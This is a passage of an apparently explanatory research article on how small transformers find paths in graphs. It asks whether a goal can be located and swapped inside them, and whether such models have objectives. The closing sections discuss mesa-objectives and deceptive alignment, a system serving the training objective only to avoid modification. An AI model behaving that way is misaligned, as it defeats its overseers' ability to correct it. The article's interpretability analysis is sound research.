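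The proof of learning assumes that the first layer is fixed in advance, that training adjusts only some of the weights in the second, and that all the training examples are relabelled copies of one small graph. Even so, the learned rule works on every directed graph with the same number of nodes. When Ma and Sojoudi simulated the training process, the network eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 search states they tested, which came from 300 random 16-node graphs.

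They also prove that a single layer can't do this efficiently. On graphs with many edges, the product of the number of attention heads, the width and the numerical precision must grow with the square of the number of nodes. With two layers, this product needs to grow only slightly faster than linearly. The extra layer copies each edge's tail node into the position of its head node, which is also the first step in the model that Brinkmann and colleagues analysed.

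### Storing one graph in the weights

In the methods so far, the graph is in the prompt, and the network can handle a new one each time. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies models that always work on the same graph. The prompt contains only a start node and a goal, and the model must write a path between them. The model learns the graph from example paths during training and is tested on pairs of start and goal nodes that it has not seen together.

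Two stored tables are enough for this task. An adjacency table records which nodes have an edge from the current node, and a reachability table records which nodes can reach the goal. In a simplified one-layer transformer, the score for each possible next node *k* is the sum of one entry from each table:

$$\text{score}(k) = W^M_{\text{current},\,k} + W^V_{\text{goal},\,k}$$

If the tables held only ones and zeros, the scores at R would be as follows:

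| Possible next node | R | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge from R? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can reach E? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score for goal E** | 1 | **2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Can reach B? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score for goal B** | 1 | 1 | **2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the goal token selects a different row of the reachability table, while the row for the current node stays the same. Each step needs only two rows and an addition, so the model doesn't follow any chain of edges when it answers. The nine-entry table in the last section worked in a similar way, but needed a separate entry for every combination of current node and goal. Splitting the information into two tables lets the model handle some combinations it never saw in training.

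In support of this account, Wang and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with suitable weights can find a valid path for every possible pair, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. For the simplified model, they also prove that training lowers the weights for edges that never appear in the example paths, while the weights for edges that do appear can't keep falling. The same holds for the reachability weights. They also found both tables in the weights of transformers they trained, although the reachability table was incomplete.

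#### Routes that the model can't put together

The reachability table has gaps because the model records that a node can reach a goal only if the node appears after the start on a training path to that goal. Suppose the training paths on the example tree include A → C → E, R → A → C → F, and another path that contains the edge from R to B. Together, these paths contain every edge on the route from R to E. But the only training path to E starts at A, so the model has recorded only C and E as able to reach E.

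When the model must go from R to E, A and B each get a point for having an edge from R, and neither gets a point for reaching E, so the goal doesn't help it choose A over B. A person could work out that A leads to C and C leads to E, but adding two table entries can't combine those two steps. If the training paths had included R, A, C, E instead, the model could also have found the unseen route from A to E, because C would have been recorded as a node that reaches E.

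In the experiments, accuracy was high overall but fell significantly when a route required joining stretches from different training paths. Wang and colleagues found results consistent with this on Blocksworld, a planning test of rearranging stacks of blocks.

A goal swap can fail in this way even if the model has often reached the new goal node, because the training paths may not have covered that part of the route. The previous section's guarantee applies to such a swap only if the accuracy figure comes from a test that includes pairs of this kind.

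### Writing the path backwards first

The model that Brinkmann and colleagues analysed climbs from the goal inside its layers, which limits how far it can go in one pass. A model can avoid this limit by writing each step of the climb as output. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer with two attention heads can learn to do this, writing the path from the goal to the root and then reversing it.

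Each step of the output is a pair of nodes with a marker for the current stage. For goal E, the full output is:

| Step | Pair | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E, C | backward |
| 2 | C, A | backward |
| 3 | A, R | backward |
| 4 | R, A | forward |
| 5 | A, C | forward |
| 6 | C, E | forward |

The first head produces the next pair by finding an entry whose second node matches the last node written, then writing that entry with its two nodes swapped. In the backward stage, the head gives more weight to the edges in the prompt, so the edge from C to E becomes the pair E, C, and the edge from A to C becomes C, A. In the forward stage, it gives more weight to pairs from the backward stage, so C, A becomes A, C.

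The second head controls the stage marker. It keeps the backward marker until the last node written matches the root in the prompt, and then switches to the forward marker. A model that wrote only the backward path would need just one head.

In Yang and colleagues' network, the goal token sets the node from which the first step starts. After that, the network continues from the last pair it wrote. Swapping the goal at the start therefore changes the whole written path, but the edges in the prompt and the rules for using them stay the same. If someone changed the goal token to another leaf after the first step, the trained network would still complete the path to E. The model in Brinkmann and colleagues' study instead copies the goal from the prompt again at each position on the path.

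Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent brings the training loss as close to zero as desired, and that the trained network works on trees of other shapes and sizes. The proof assumes that the training trees are perfect binary trees, in which every node except the leaves has two children and all leaves are at the same depth. It also assumes that the vectors for different nodes are at right angles to one another. In an experiment, they trained the network on trees three levels deep and tested it on 1,024 random trees in which nodes had up to three children. The test loss also fell to zero.

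The training labels include both the backward path and the stage markers, so training teaches this network the order in which to search. The result shows that a very small transformer can learn the procedure from such examples, but not that a model would discover it from forward paths alone, as the six-layer model did. The result is consistent with Bachmann and Nagarajan's earlier finding that writing the path backwards makes the path-star task easy to learn.

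### How the four methods compare

Other methods are possible. For example, *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a shortest-path model that uses distances between learned vectors for edges, without climbing from layer to layer. The table compares the four main methods above. For the method that finds what every node can reach, it uses the version with look-ahead.

| | Search back from the goal | Find what every node can reach | Store one graph in the weights | Write the path backwards first |
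|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where is the graph?** | In the prompt | In the prompt | In the weights | In the prompt |
| **How does the goal enter?** | The first layer copies it to the final position, and the climb starts there | The last layer checks which sets contain it | It selects a row of the reachability table | It is the starting point of the written path |
| **What stays the same under another goal?** | The edge vectors and the paths in the registers | All the reachable sets | The current node's row of edges | The edges and the rules for choosing the next pair |
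| **Does the model search when it runs?** | Yes, within its layers | Yes, within its layers | No, it looks up stored results | Yes, in its output |
| **Can it handle a new graph?** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the graph is a tree |
| **What is the evidence?** | Analysis of a trained six-layer model | A proof for hand-chosen weights, and partial support from trained models | Proofs for a simplified model, and tables found in trained models | A proof that training works when the labels include the backward path |

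## Is the goal stored separately from the search?

The methods in the last section all start from the same goal token, but the goal stays recognisable for more layers in some than in others. A network that searches back from the goal mixes it with other nodes by the second layer, while one that works out what every node can reach could carry the goal unchanged almost to the last layer. This matters for Wentworth's plan, which only works if there is a place inside the network where someone can write in a new goal.

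### Three conditions

To look for a separate goal representation at a given layer, an experimenter picks a candidate, which may be one vector, part of a vector or a set of vectors, and checks three things:

- Transfer: when the experimenter copies the candidate from a run on one graph into a run on another, the model gives the path in the second graph to the first run's goal.
- Sameness: for a given goal, the candidate has the same value whatever the graph.
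- Sole route: no other activation carries the goal to the output.

Write *z*(*G*, *g*) for the candidate's value on graph *G* with goal *g*, and *f*(*G*, *g*; *z* ← *v*) for the model's output when the experimenter overwrites the candidate with *v*. The conditions are then

$$f(G_2, g_2;\, z \leftarrow z(G_1, g_1)) = \text{the path to } g_1 \text{ in } G_2$$

$$z(G_1, g) = z(G_2, g)$$

$$f(G, g;\, z \leftarrow v) = f(G, g';\, z \leftarrow v)$$

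The last line means that once *v* is in place, the goal token makes no difference. Comparing the scores for every node is best here, because a weak second copy of the goal could shift the scores without changing the model's top choice. Matching scores are not enough by themselves, since scores also match for a copy of the goal that nothing reads.

For an example, let the first graph be the tree from the earlier sections, with goal E and correct path A, C, E. Let the second be a star with three arms, in which R leads to B, C and D, B leads to E, C leads to A, and D leads to F. The star's goal is F, so its correct path is D, F. After the experimenter copies a candidate from the tree run into the star run, the model's first step on the star gives a clue to what the candidate carried:

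| First step on the star | What the candidate probably carried |
|---|---|
| B | The goal E, which the model then found on the star |
| C | Part of the tree's route to E |
| A | The finished answer for the tree |
| D | Nothing that affected this step |

### Why success in an early layer proves nothing new

Before the first layer, the goal token's embedding, the vector that the network looks up for that token, meets all three conditions in any accurate model. Copying E's embedding into the star prompt is equivalent to changing the goal token to E, so an accurate model answers B, E. The network looks up the same vector for E on every graph, and nothing else in the prompt marks a node as the goal. This would be true even if the model were a lookup table that happened to cover both graphs, so it is more useful to test how many layers into the network the conditions still hold.

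Patching an early layer has the same weakness. If the network has only moved the goal from one position to another, a patch at the new position gives the later layers the same input as changing the goal token would. An accurate model will then find a path to the new goal, so we learn nothing new from the patch. A patch is informative only at a depth where the network could have combined the goal with the graph.

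Patching every layer together can also amount to changing the tokens. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it moved through a grid towards a goal square. They made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, chose pairs with no best move in common, and copied activations between the two runs. Patching layer 7, 15 or 23 alone never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all the layers together changed the move, but only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the answer.

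Neither of those successes is evidence of a separate goal. Overwriting the grid tokens in every layer changes the grid information available to all later tokens, much as editing the prompt would. Overwriting the token before the answer in every layer includes the last layer, where the move has already been determined. The failures are more informative because they suggest that the goal had already reached other positions by layer 7, so no single site was its only route to the output. Arghal and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and they tested only three layers individually.

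### What can a probe show about a goal that is in the prompt?

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to label each grid square from a few of the same model's activations. A two-layer probe found 83% to 99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, but often marked neighbouring squares too. The probe could therefore recover the goal's approximate location, even though single-layer patches at the same tokens had no effect.

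If the prompt contains the goal, it is unsurprising that a probe can decode it, because attention can copy the goal to any later position and the residual stream keeps it unless something cancels it out. A successful probe is most informative at a position that could not have held the goal before. For example, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a goal probe on the path positions, and its success shows that the first layer moves the goal there. It does not show that the goal stays separate from the graph afterwards.

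High accuracy may also come from the probe's own capacity, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns. The usual check comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They train the same kind of probe on random labels, which it can learn only by its own effort, and calculate

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

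Comparing a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task works less well when the prompt supplies the goal. Suppose the control task gives each of 16 nodes a random code name and asks for the goal's code name. If the goal is plainly readable, a linear probe can learn the code names as easily as the real names, so selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is close to zero. If every prompt instead gets its own random label, selectivity is high even when the network has only copied the goal token.

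A fair baseline should account for any accuracy a probe could reach without detecting the property it is meant to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives an example from another task, using probes that predict whether patching in a particular hidden state will lead the model to the right answer. Hidden states from early in the written reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. One of the control tasks therefore shuffles the labels only among states from the same position. The real probes still did better, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

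A similar calculation is possible for a goal probe on the example tree, where the goal is equally likely to be any of the four leaves:

| What the probe can detect | Share of goals it can name |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/7 |
| Which nodes are leaves | 1/4 |
| Which nodes are leaves, and the correct first step | 1/2 |

The last figure is 1/2 because a first step to B identifies the goal, while a first step to A leaves three possible goals. A probe that correctly decodes half the goals from a late layer may therefore be relying only on the model's answer.

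Running the same probe on an untrained network would show how much the architecture spreads goal information around without any learning. Training a probe on one family of graphs and testing it on a very different one would test whether the network encodes the goal in the same way on both. The raw input is also a useful baseline, and goal probes in the simplified-Minecraft agent did no better than that baseline.

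Even a probe that beats all these baselines shows only that the information is present. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes finding a representation with a probe and then intervening on it. When the representation is of a goal, the transfer test is that second step.

### How long does the goal stay separate in a backward search?

The tree model that Brinkmann and colleagues analysed copies the goal to the start node's position in layer 1, then adds one ancestor per layer. Their account of the mechanism allows a prediction of what would happen if an experimenter copied the vector at that position from the tree run into the star run:

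| Copied after | Nodes it holds from the tree | Predicted first step on the star |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | E | B, towards the moved goal |
| Layer 2 | E, C | C, the wrong arm |
| Layer 3 | E, C, A | C, the wrong arm |
| Layer 4 | E, C, A, R | A, which is not next to R |

After layer 1, the later layers climb the star from E to B and then R, and the model steps to B. After layer 2, the vector also holds C, E's parent on the tree. The head in layer 3 continues from C, the newest node, and finds the star's edge from R to C, which leads the model into the wrong arm. By layer 4, the vector holds the tree's whole route.

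These results are inferred, since nobody has published this experiment. The model trained only on binary trees, so a real test would need graphs without a three-way fork. If the predictions are right, transfer succeeds after the first of six layers but fails after the second. A goal probe might not detect the change, because E remains in the residual stream. Moving only the part of the vector that encodes E wouldn't make transfer work after layer 2, because the next head climbs from the node that layer 2 wrote.

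Brinkmann and colleagues' causal scrubbing tests came close to measuring whether the model represents a goal the same way in different graphs. Swapping the layer 1 head's output between trees with the same goal did little harm to performance, so the head's information about the goal is nearly interchangeable between graphs. The layer 2 swaps required only that the trees share the goal's parent, which suggests that this layer's output identifies the parent rather than the goal. The researchers designed all these swaps to leave the correct answer unchanged, so the results don't show whether swapping in output for a different goal would redirect the path.

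The sole-route condition is harder to satisfy, because the model copies the goal separately for each step of the path. Changing the copy at R's position would change only the first step. On the star, the model would move to B and then read the original goal, F, which it can't reach from there. So the right candidate is the set of copies at all the path positions.

### Designs that use the goal last

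Ma and Sojoudi's look-ahead network should keep the goal separate for much longer, because it uses the goal only in its last layer. If the candidate is all the copies of the goal that the first layer makes, all three conditions follow from the construction at every depth between the first layer and the last. Moving these copies into a run on another graph would have the same effect as changing that run's goal token. This is the clearest case of a separate goal among the pathfinding networks, but the researchers chose the network's weights by hand.

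There is much less evidence about trained networks. The merging that Saparov and colleagues found is consistent with a design that compares the goal with finished sets at the end. But their models have no causal mask, so it is only an inference that the goal stays out of those sets until then. The vector at the goal token's position may also gather a set of connected nodes, as every other node's vector does. If so, that vector would stop meeting the sameness condition after one merge, even if the model used the goal only at the end.

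The conditions are of little use for testing a model that stores only one graph in its weights, because an experimenter has no second graph to move the goal to or compare it with.

### The maze-transformer project

One research project set out to find and change a goal inside a pathfinding transformer. Michael Ivanitskiy's original proposal, *Understanding Search in Transformers*, listed retargeting the search among the project's aims. In the best case, the team would learn to detect and set the states that a transformer targets, though Ivanitskiy did not think this particularly likely. The project's 2023 plan, *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, includes the hypothesis that some layers represent the target explicitly. It also proposes a long-run experiment that would intervene on the model's goal representation, "if it exists".

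The team's first paper, *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023), looked for a representation of the maze instead. The researchers gave each model a shuffled list of connections between squares, followed by the start, the target and the path. Their main model, "jirpy", has about 9.6 million parameters and trained on mazes with forks. They trained a separate linear probe for each side of each square, all reading the vector at the single token just before the path. The probes worked best in layer 2, where they could reconstruct almost the whole maze. The researchers point out that some of this accuracy was trivial to achieve because the outer walls are always present.

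They did not train a probe for the target or intervene on activations. In a smaller model called "hallway", which was trained on mazes without forks, they found an attention head that attends to the marker just after the target. They suggest that a later head might read the target itself, one token earlier, but they did not test this.

Their behavioural results show why a transfer test has to check the whole path. On 6×6 mazes with forks, both models often went through walls but still finished on the target:

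| | jirpy | hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Path ended on the target | 99.2% | 94.5% |
| Path went through no walls | 84.0% | 37.5% |
| Path was exactly correct | 82.4% | 24.2% |

The hallway model had not trained on mazes like these, yet it almost always ended its path on the right square. The target can evidently influence where a path ends even when the model has not found a route there. A patch that changed only this influence would still produce a path ending on the new target, so checking the last square would not be enough to show that the patch had redirected the search.

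The second paper, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), added interventions. Its two models, "Stan" and "Terry", each had six layers and about 19 million parameters, and solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes respectively. Previous attempts to steer maze models along directions found by linear probes had failed. This time the team used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Terry represents each connection in the maze with a single feature, while Stan uses two, one of which is common to all connections.

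Spies and colleagues then switched these features on and off, using 200 examples for each connection. When they switched on the feature for a missing connection, the model often changed its path as if the passage were open. Switching features off worked less well. These features therefore help determine the path, which the first paper's probes could not establish.

All these interventions changed the maze and left the target alone, which is the reverse of the transfer test. The team made the changes at the semicolons between connections, which come before the target in the prompt. The causal mask prevents those positions from receiving any information about the target, whatever the model has learned. Being able to change the maze without changing the target therefore does not show that the model has learned to store them separately.

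The goal intervention remained future work for the project. A poster, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, lists retargeting among its next steps, and a later proposal, *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, lists it as one of several possible directions. There is no known published result from either. Ivanitskiy completed a dissertation on interpretability in 2026, but the university's announcement, *Large language model safety research wins Rath Award* (2026), mentions neither mazes nor retargeting.

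*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) did move activations between mazes, but in a different architecture, which updates two streams of activations over several steps. Copying one stream from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points at every step tested, while erasing it at a single step never reduced the share by more than 4.5 points. However, the researchers copied the whole stream, including anything it held about the maze as well as the goal. They also counted only valid paths between the start and goal of the receiving maze, so a path to the copied goal would presumably have counted as a failure.

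### Networks designed to keep the goal separate

Some reinforcement learning methods separate the goal from the rest of the computation on purpose, and they show what a positive finding might look like. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good outcomes, and a value function estimates how much reward the system can expect from a given state. In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues proposed universal value function approximators, which take the goal as a second input. One version computes a vector from the state *s* and another from the goal *g*, and combines them only at the end:

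$$V(s, g) \approx \phi(s) \cdot \psi(g)$$

On the example tree, *φ*(*s*) could have a 1 for each node that *s* can reach and a 0 for every other node, and *ψ*(*g*) could have a single 1 in the goal's place. For goal E, the product is 1 at A and 0 at B, so a system at R should step to A. For goal B, the product is 0 at A and 1 at B, so the system should step to B. The designs that use the goal last make the same comparison.

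Here *ψ*(*g*) meets the sameness and sole-route conditions by design, because the network computes it from the goal alone and the goal affects the output only through it. It also meets the transfer condition if *φ* takes the graph as an input and is accurate on new graphs. Another version of the method feeds both the state and the goal into one ordinary network. That network could give the same values and change its choices just as well when the goal changes, but its design wouldn't force it to keep the goal separate. The equation describes what both networks compute, not how they compute it.

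Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, put the goal in a vector of reward weights *w*. The method assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features of that step. For a policy *π*, which is a rule for choosing actions, the value of taking action *a* in state *s* is then

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) = \psi^{\pi}(s, a) \cdot w$$

where *ψ*<sup>*π*</sup>(*s*, *a*) is the discounted total of each feature that the system can expect if it takes *a* and then follows *π*. A new goal needs only a new *w*.

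But the predictions in *ψ*<sup>*π*</sup> depend on the policy, which the system may have learned for a different goal. Suppose the features record which node the system has just reached, and the policy always takes the route A, C, E. If *w* now rewards reaching D, which is one step from A, the step from R to A still scores zero because the policy goes from A to C and never reaches D. Barreto and colleagues reduce the problem by storing several policies and choosing the action that scores best under any of them. So even when *w* is fully separate, the system's performance on a new goal depends on which goals it has trained for.

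In a trained transformer, the equivalent of *ψ*(*g*) or *w* would be a vector well past the first layer. For a given goal, it would be the same on every graph, and replacing it would redirect the whole path.

### Does a goal have to be separate to be useful?

Someone who only wants to steer a model could reasonably object that these conditions are too strict. Steering only needs transfer to work often enough, which is possible even when the vector also carries other information. In Stan, for example, the code for maze connections includes a feature common to all of them, yet switching on the specific feature at unrelated semicolons still worked in 35% of cases. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found similar evidence for goals in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, where they partly controlled a maze-solving agent by changing eleven channels that track its goal.

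The objection is a good reason to report transfer as a success rate for each layer rather than as a pass or fail. A vector that redirects 80% of paths from halfway through the network would be useful even if it failed the sameness condition.

Mixing does make the goal harder to edit, though. If a vector combines the goal with its ancestors, the right replacement is different for every graph, so whoever edits it must already know part of the route. In a pathfinding task, an experimenter can get the replacement by running the model with another goal token and copying the result. This isn't possible in a network with no goal token to change, which is where Wentworth's plan would be most useful. If the goal were stored separately, someone could replace it without knowing the route and leave the network to find it.

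## Does a model that reads its goal from the prompt have an objective of its own?

On the example tree, an accurate model at R steps to A when the goal token is E and to B when the goal token is B. There are three ways to describe what such a model is after:

- It has one fixed objective, which is to reach whichever node the goal token names.
- It has a different objective on every prompt, such as reaching E on one and reaching B on the next.
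- It has no objective, only a procedure that turns a graph and a goal into a path.

Finding a separate goal representation would not settle whether the model has an objective of its own. A calculator may store the divisor in a separate register, but changing the divisor from 5 to 7 doesn't give the calculator a new objective.

### One function or many

The fixed objective is a function that scores a path *y* in graph *G*, given a start *s* and a goal *g*:

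$$U(G, s, g, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ is a path from } s \text{ to } g \text{ in } G \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Setting *g* to E gives a function *U*<sub>E</sub> that rewards only paths to E, and setting it to B gives *U*<sub>B</sub>. The single function therefore contains the same information as the collection of goal-specific functions. Flint's definition of a target set has the same ambiguity.

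Knowing how a program works may not settle what its objective is. NicholasKees and janus describe the target in A\* as a coordinate, which a distance estimate uses to guide the search. The test for reaching it is in the code, and the coordinate is in memory. Someone who has read all the code can still say either that A\* has one objective or that it gets a new one with each call.

The difference matters more to someone who wants to edit the program. Changing the goal coordinate sends A\* to another node, but making it look for the longest path or avoid node 7 requires changing the code that evaluates routes. NicholasKees and janus add that nobody yet knows what form a target would take in a network's learned search.

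The claim that the model has no objective means that nothing in the network scores possible outcomes. This is a factual claim about the network, but we can't test it by looking at the network's outputs.

### Why behaviour fits all three descriptions

The nine-entry table of next moves reaches every goal on the example tree without scoring anything. A program that lists every path and keeps the one ending at the goal makes the same nine moves.

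Hubinger and colleagues formally define a system's behavioral objective as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works out a reward function from behaviour, would recover. They accept that arguably every system has one, even a brick or a bottle cap. For a bottle cap, it may be a function that gives 1 to whatever the cap does and 0 to anything else. The cap maximizes this function by definition, so we learn nothing about the cap from the description. More generally, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, a point that Rohin Shah used in an argument about rational agents and that AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* restates.

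The tree model that Brinkmann and colleagues trained got about 45 of its 15,000 test trees wrong. A bottle-cap function for this model gives those 45 paths full marks, while "reach the named node" gives them zero. The second function is far more useful, but choosing it means treating the 45 paths as failed attempts, and the outputs don't show that the model attempted anything.

Hubinger and colleagues expect a system that optimizes to have a more meaningful behavioral objective than one that does not. That seems right, but a meaningful behavioral objective is only weak evidence that a system optimizes. Coherent behavior is a sign that some process has selected for results, and for a pathfinding model that process could be training alone.

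Another approach is to measure how well a goal predicts behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses one such definition, by MacDermott and colleagues. It counts a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the system chooses what a maximizer of that function would choose. Both an accurate pathfinding model and the nine-entry table would score highly for "reach the named node".

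Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such measures describe the fit between a system and a modelling framework, rather than an objective property of the system. One of their examples is a mouse in a grid where every move leads into a black hole, so wandering at random looks the same as seeking the hole. A graph that is a single chain from R to E has the same defect, because any model that follows edges will end at E.

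They also point out that behaviour often fits several versions of a goal. In a tree, "reach the named node", "reach it by the shortest path" and "reach it without visiting any node twice" all specify the same path.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a result that makes the problem precise. Their subject is how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person's behaviour as a policy *π*, which gives an action for every state. They then split the policy into a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each state, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. A pair fits the behaviour if

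$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their first theorem is that for every policy *π* and every reward function, some planner produces *π* from that reward function. The proof picks a planner that ignores the reward and always returns *π*. Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function unless we also assume something about how that person plans.

The table applies this to the example tree. The state is the current node and the goal token, and the policy is the nine-entry table of moves. The last two columns show the rewards each planner considers at R when the goal is E.

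| Planner | Reward function | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead and picks the highest total | 1 for arriving at the named node | 1 | 0 |
| Looks ahead and picks the lowest total | −1 for arriving at the named node | −1 | 0 |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for making the move in the table | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for making the move in the table | −1 | 0 |
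| Makes the move in the table and ignores rewards | 0 for everything | 0 | 0 |

All five pairs move to A here and agree on the other eight entries. The planner that looks ahead for the highest total reward matches the description with one fixed objective, while the planner that ignores rewards matches the one with no objective. We could get a different objective on every prompt by taking the goal token out of the state and treating the behaviour under each goal as a separate policy with its own reward.

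Every language model fits the pair that picks the highest immediate reward when it outputs its top-scoring token, though that pair may look contrived. The model's logits can serve as the reward function, which the model then perfectly maximizes, but this description adds no information beyond a list of the model's outputs.

#### Would more tests or a preference for simplicity help?

Testing the model on more graphs does not remove this ambiguity, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. Arghal and colleagues list conditions under which behavioural experiments can, in principle, identify a goal. The agent must see its whole environment, choose optimally for its goal and generalize perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter must be able to design those environments. They doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions.

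A small pathfinding model comes much closer. It receives the whole graph as input, it is almost always right, and an experimenter can give it any graph. But the condition that it chooses optimally for its goal assumes that it has one. If we grant that assumption, experiments can help to show which goal the model has, but they can't show that it has one at all.

The obvious reply is to choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Any pair that fits produces *π* when the planner acts on the reward, and a few more lines of code turn *π* into a planner that ignores rewards, written *p*<sub>*π*</sub>. For every pair that fits,

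$$K(p_\pi, 0) \leq K(p, R) + c$$

where *c* is a small constant in any reasonable programming language. The pair with no reward is therefore always close to the simplest. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds very little, so simplicity can't reliably distinguish an agent that wants E from one that hates E and plans as badly as possible.

The second half of the argument is much weaker for a pathfinding model. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a sensible account of a human to be far from the simplest, because it would have to specify the form and extent of many particular biases. A nearly perfect pathfinding model makes few errors that need explaining, so "search for a path to the named node" might well be the shortest description of what it does. Even then, we could call the same short program a planner with a goal or a procedure without one.

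Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about rewards or rationality that can't come from observation alone. Observers usually have little besides behaviour to go on when they study a person, but they can also look at a small transformer's computation, which may show that some of the descriptions that fit its behaviour are wrong.

### Who makes the outermost call?

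Shah and Wentworth discussed a similar problem in the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Shah described two systems that might contain a search:

- In one, the whole system is a search. Its weights hold a model of the world and a goal function, and it runs A\* from the current state and carries out the first action of the resulting plan. The goal function is its mesa-objective.
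- In the other, search is a subroutine. The rest of the system thinks of useful subgoals, turns each into a problem specification, passes it to the subroutine and acts on the result.

Wentworth had roughly the system with the subroutine in mind, though much of the work of choosing subgoals would happen inside the search. Shah had been assuming the other kind, because the system with a subroutine did not seem to him to be a mesa-optimizer. He asked, "what would its mesa objective be?"

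Shah also asked what retargeting would mean in such a system. If it meant replacing the part that chooses subgoals with a fixed concept such as "user intent", this might cripple the system. Shah wondered why, if the system would still work after that change, training had not already put a fixed concept of reward there.

Wentworth answered that a good search calls itself on smaller problems, so retargeting should change only the "outermost call", which sets the overall problem, and let the search generate its own subproblems. Shah agreed that this design was plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting it would fail, but still expected real systems to rely more on heuristics tuned to their training.

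In a pathfinding transformer, the outermost call, "find a path from R to E", comes from the prompt. The experimenter's program generates the graphs and picks the goal at random. In Shah's terms, this program writes the problem specifications and the network is the subroutine. Changing the goal token retargets the outermost call, but this requires no access to the network because the call comes from outside it.

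The network may still make search calls of its own. The tree model starts extra climbs at its register tokens, but it selects their starting nodes before the goal appears in the prompt, so an outer search for E can't have triggered them. A loop outside the network also makes the call for each new step of the path. The model rereads the goal from the prompt at each step, so it doesn't start setting the problem itself once the path has begun.

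This leaves untested Wentworth's proposal, which concerns systems that set problems for their own search. The main reason to retarget the outermost call in such a system is that nobody outside it chose the target. Shah's question also applies to the pathfinding network. If a subroutine that receives its problems from elsewhere has no mesa-objective, then neither does this network, however good its search is. A looser definition could count the subroutine's fixed test for a solution as an objective, but that test would be the same under every goal token, so seeing the path change would not reveal whether the network contains such a test.

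### Did the objective come from training or from the input?

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways a mesa-optimizer can come to represent the base objective. In internalization, training changes the weights until the mesa-objective matches the base objective. In modelling, the system learns about the base objective as a fact about its situation, possibly from its input, and may keep pursuing a different objective.

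They also describe a case that combines parts of both, in which training changes the mesa-objective so that it "points to" the modelled information. The system then pursues whatever its model represents as the base objective.

A goal token resembles modelling in that it arrives through the input. Because the goal changes at random from prompt to prompt, training can't build node E into the weights as a permanent goal. But training does build in the rule for using the token, since nothing in the prompt explains what the ninth position is for. If the model has an objective, the closest match is therefore an objective that points to information in the input. Otherwise, the token is an argument to a procedure, and none of these terms applies.

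The comparison is also loose because the goal token doesn't describe the base objective, which is the next-token loss and stays the same when the goal changes. In Hubinger and colleagues' account, a system that models the base objective has information about what training selects for, while a pathfinding model needs information only about which node to reach.

Modelling is a precondition for what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a system serves the base objective only to avoid modification. They say the system must also have an objective that extends across training updates, model the fact that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and expect the threat of modification to end. A prompt made of edges and node labels contains no information about whether the model is in training, and nobody has shown that a small pathfinding model meets any of these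 three conditions. Redirection would be poor evidence either way, because a deceptive model would also follow the goal token during training.

### When is a fixed preference an objective?

The weights can also favour certain outcomes whatever the goal token is. In the tree model, for example, the last two layers raise the scores of any children of the current node that are not leaves.

This preference is in the weights, applies under every goal and affects choices. To be a fixed internal objective, it would also have to be a criterion the network uses to judge outcomes, and nothing so far shows that it is. The preference comes from adding up small contributions from the edges, and that sum can favour A over B at R without the model predicting what will happen after the step.

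Brinkmann and colleagues could also read from the final position which of the current node's children are leaves, with an F1 score of 0.50 after layer 5 and 0.96 after layer 6. That the model has this information does not show that it has an objective of avoiding leaves. Every goal in training was a leaf, and the model ends its path on one almost every time, so the rest of the computation must easily override any tendency to avoid them.

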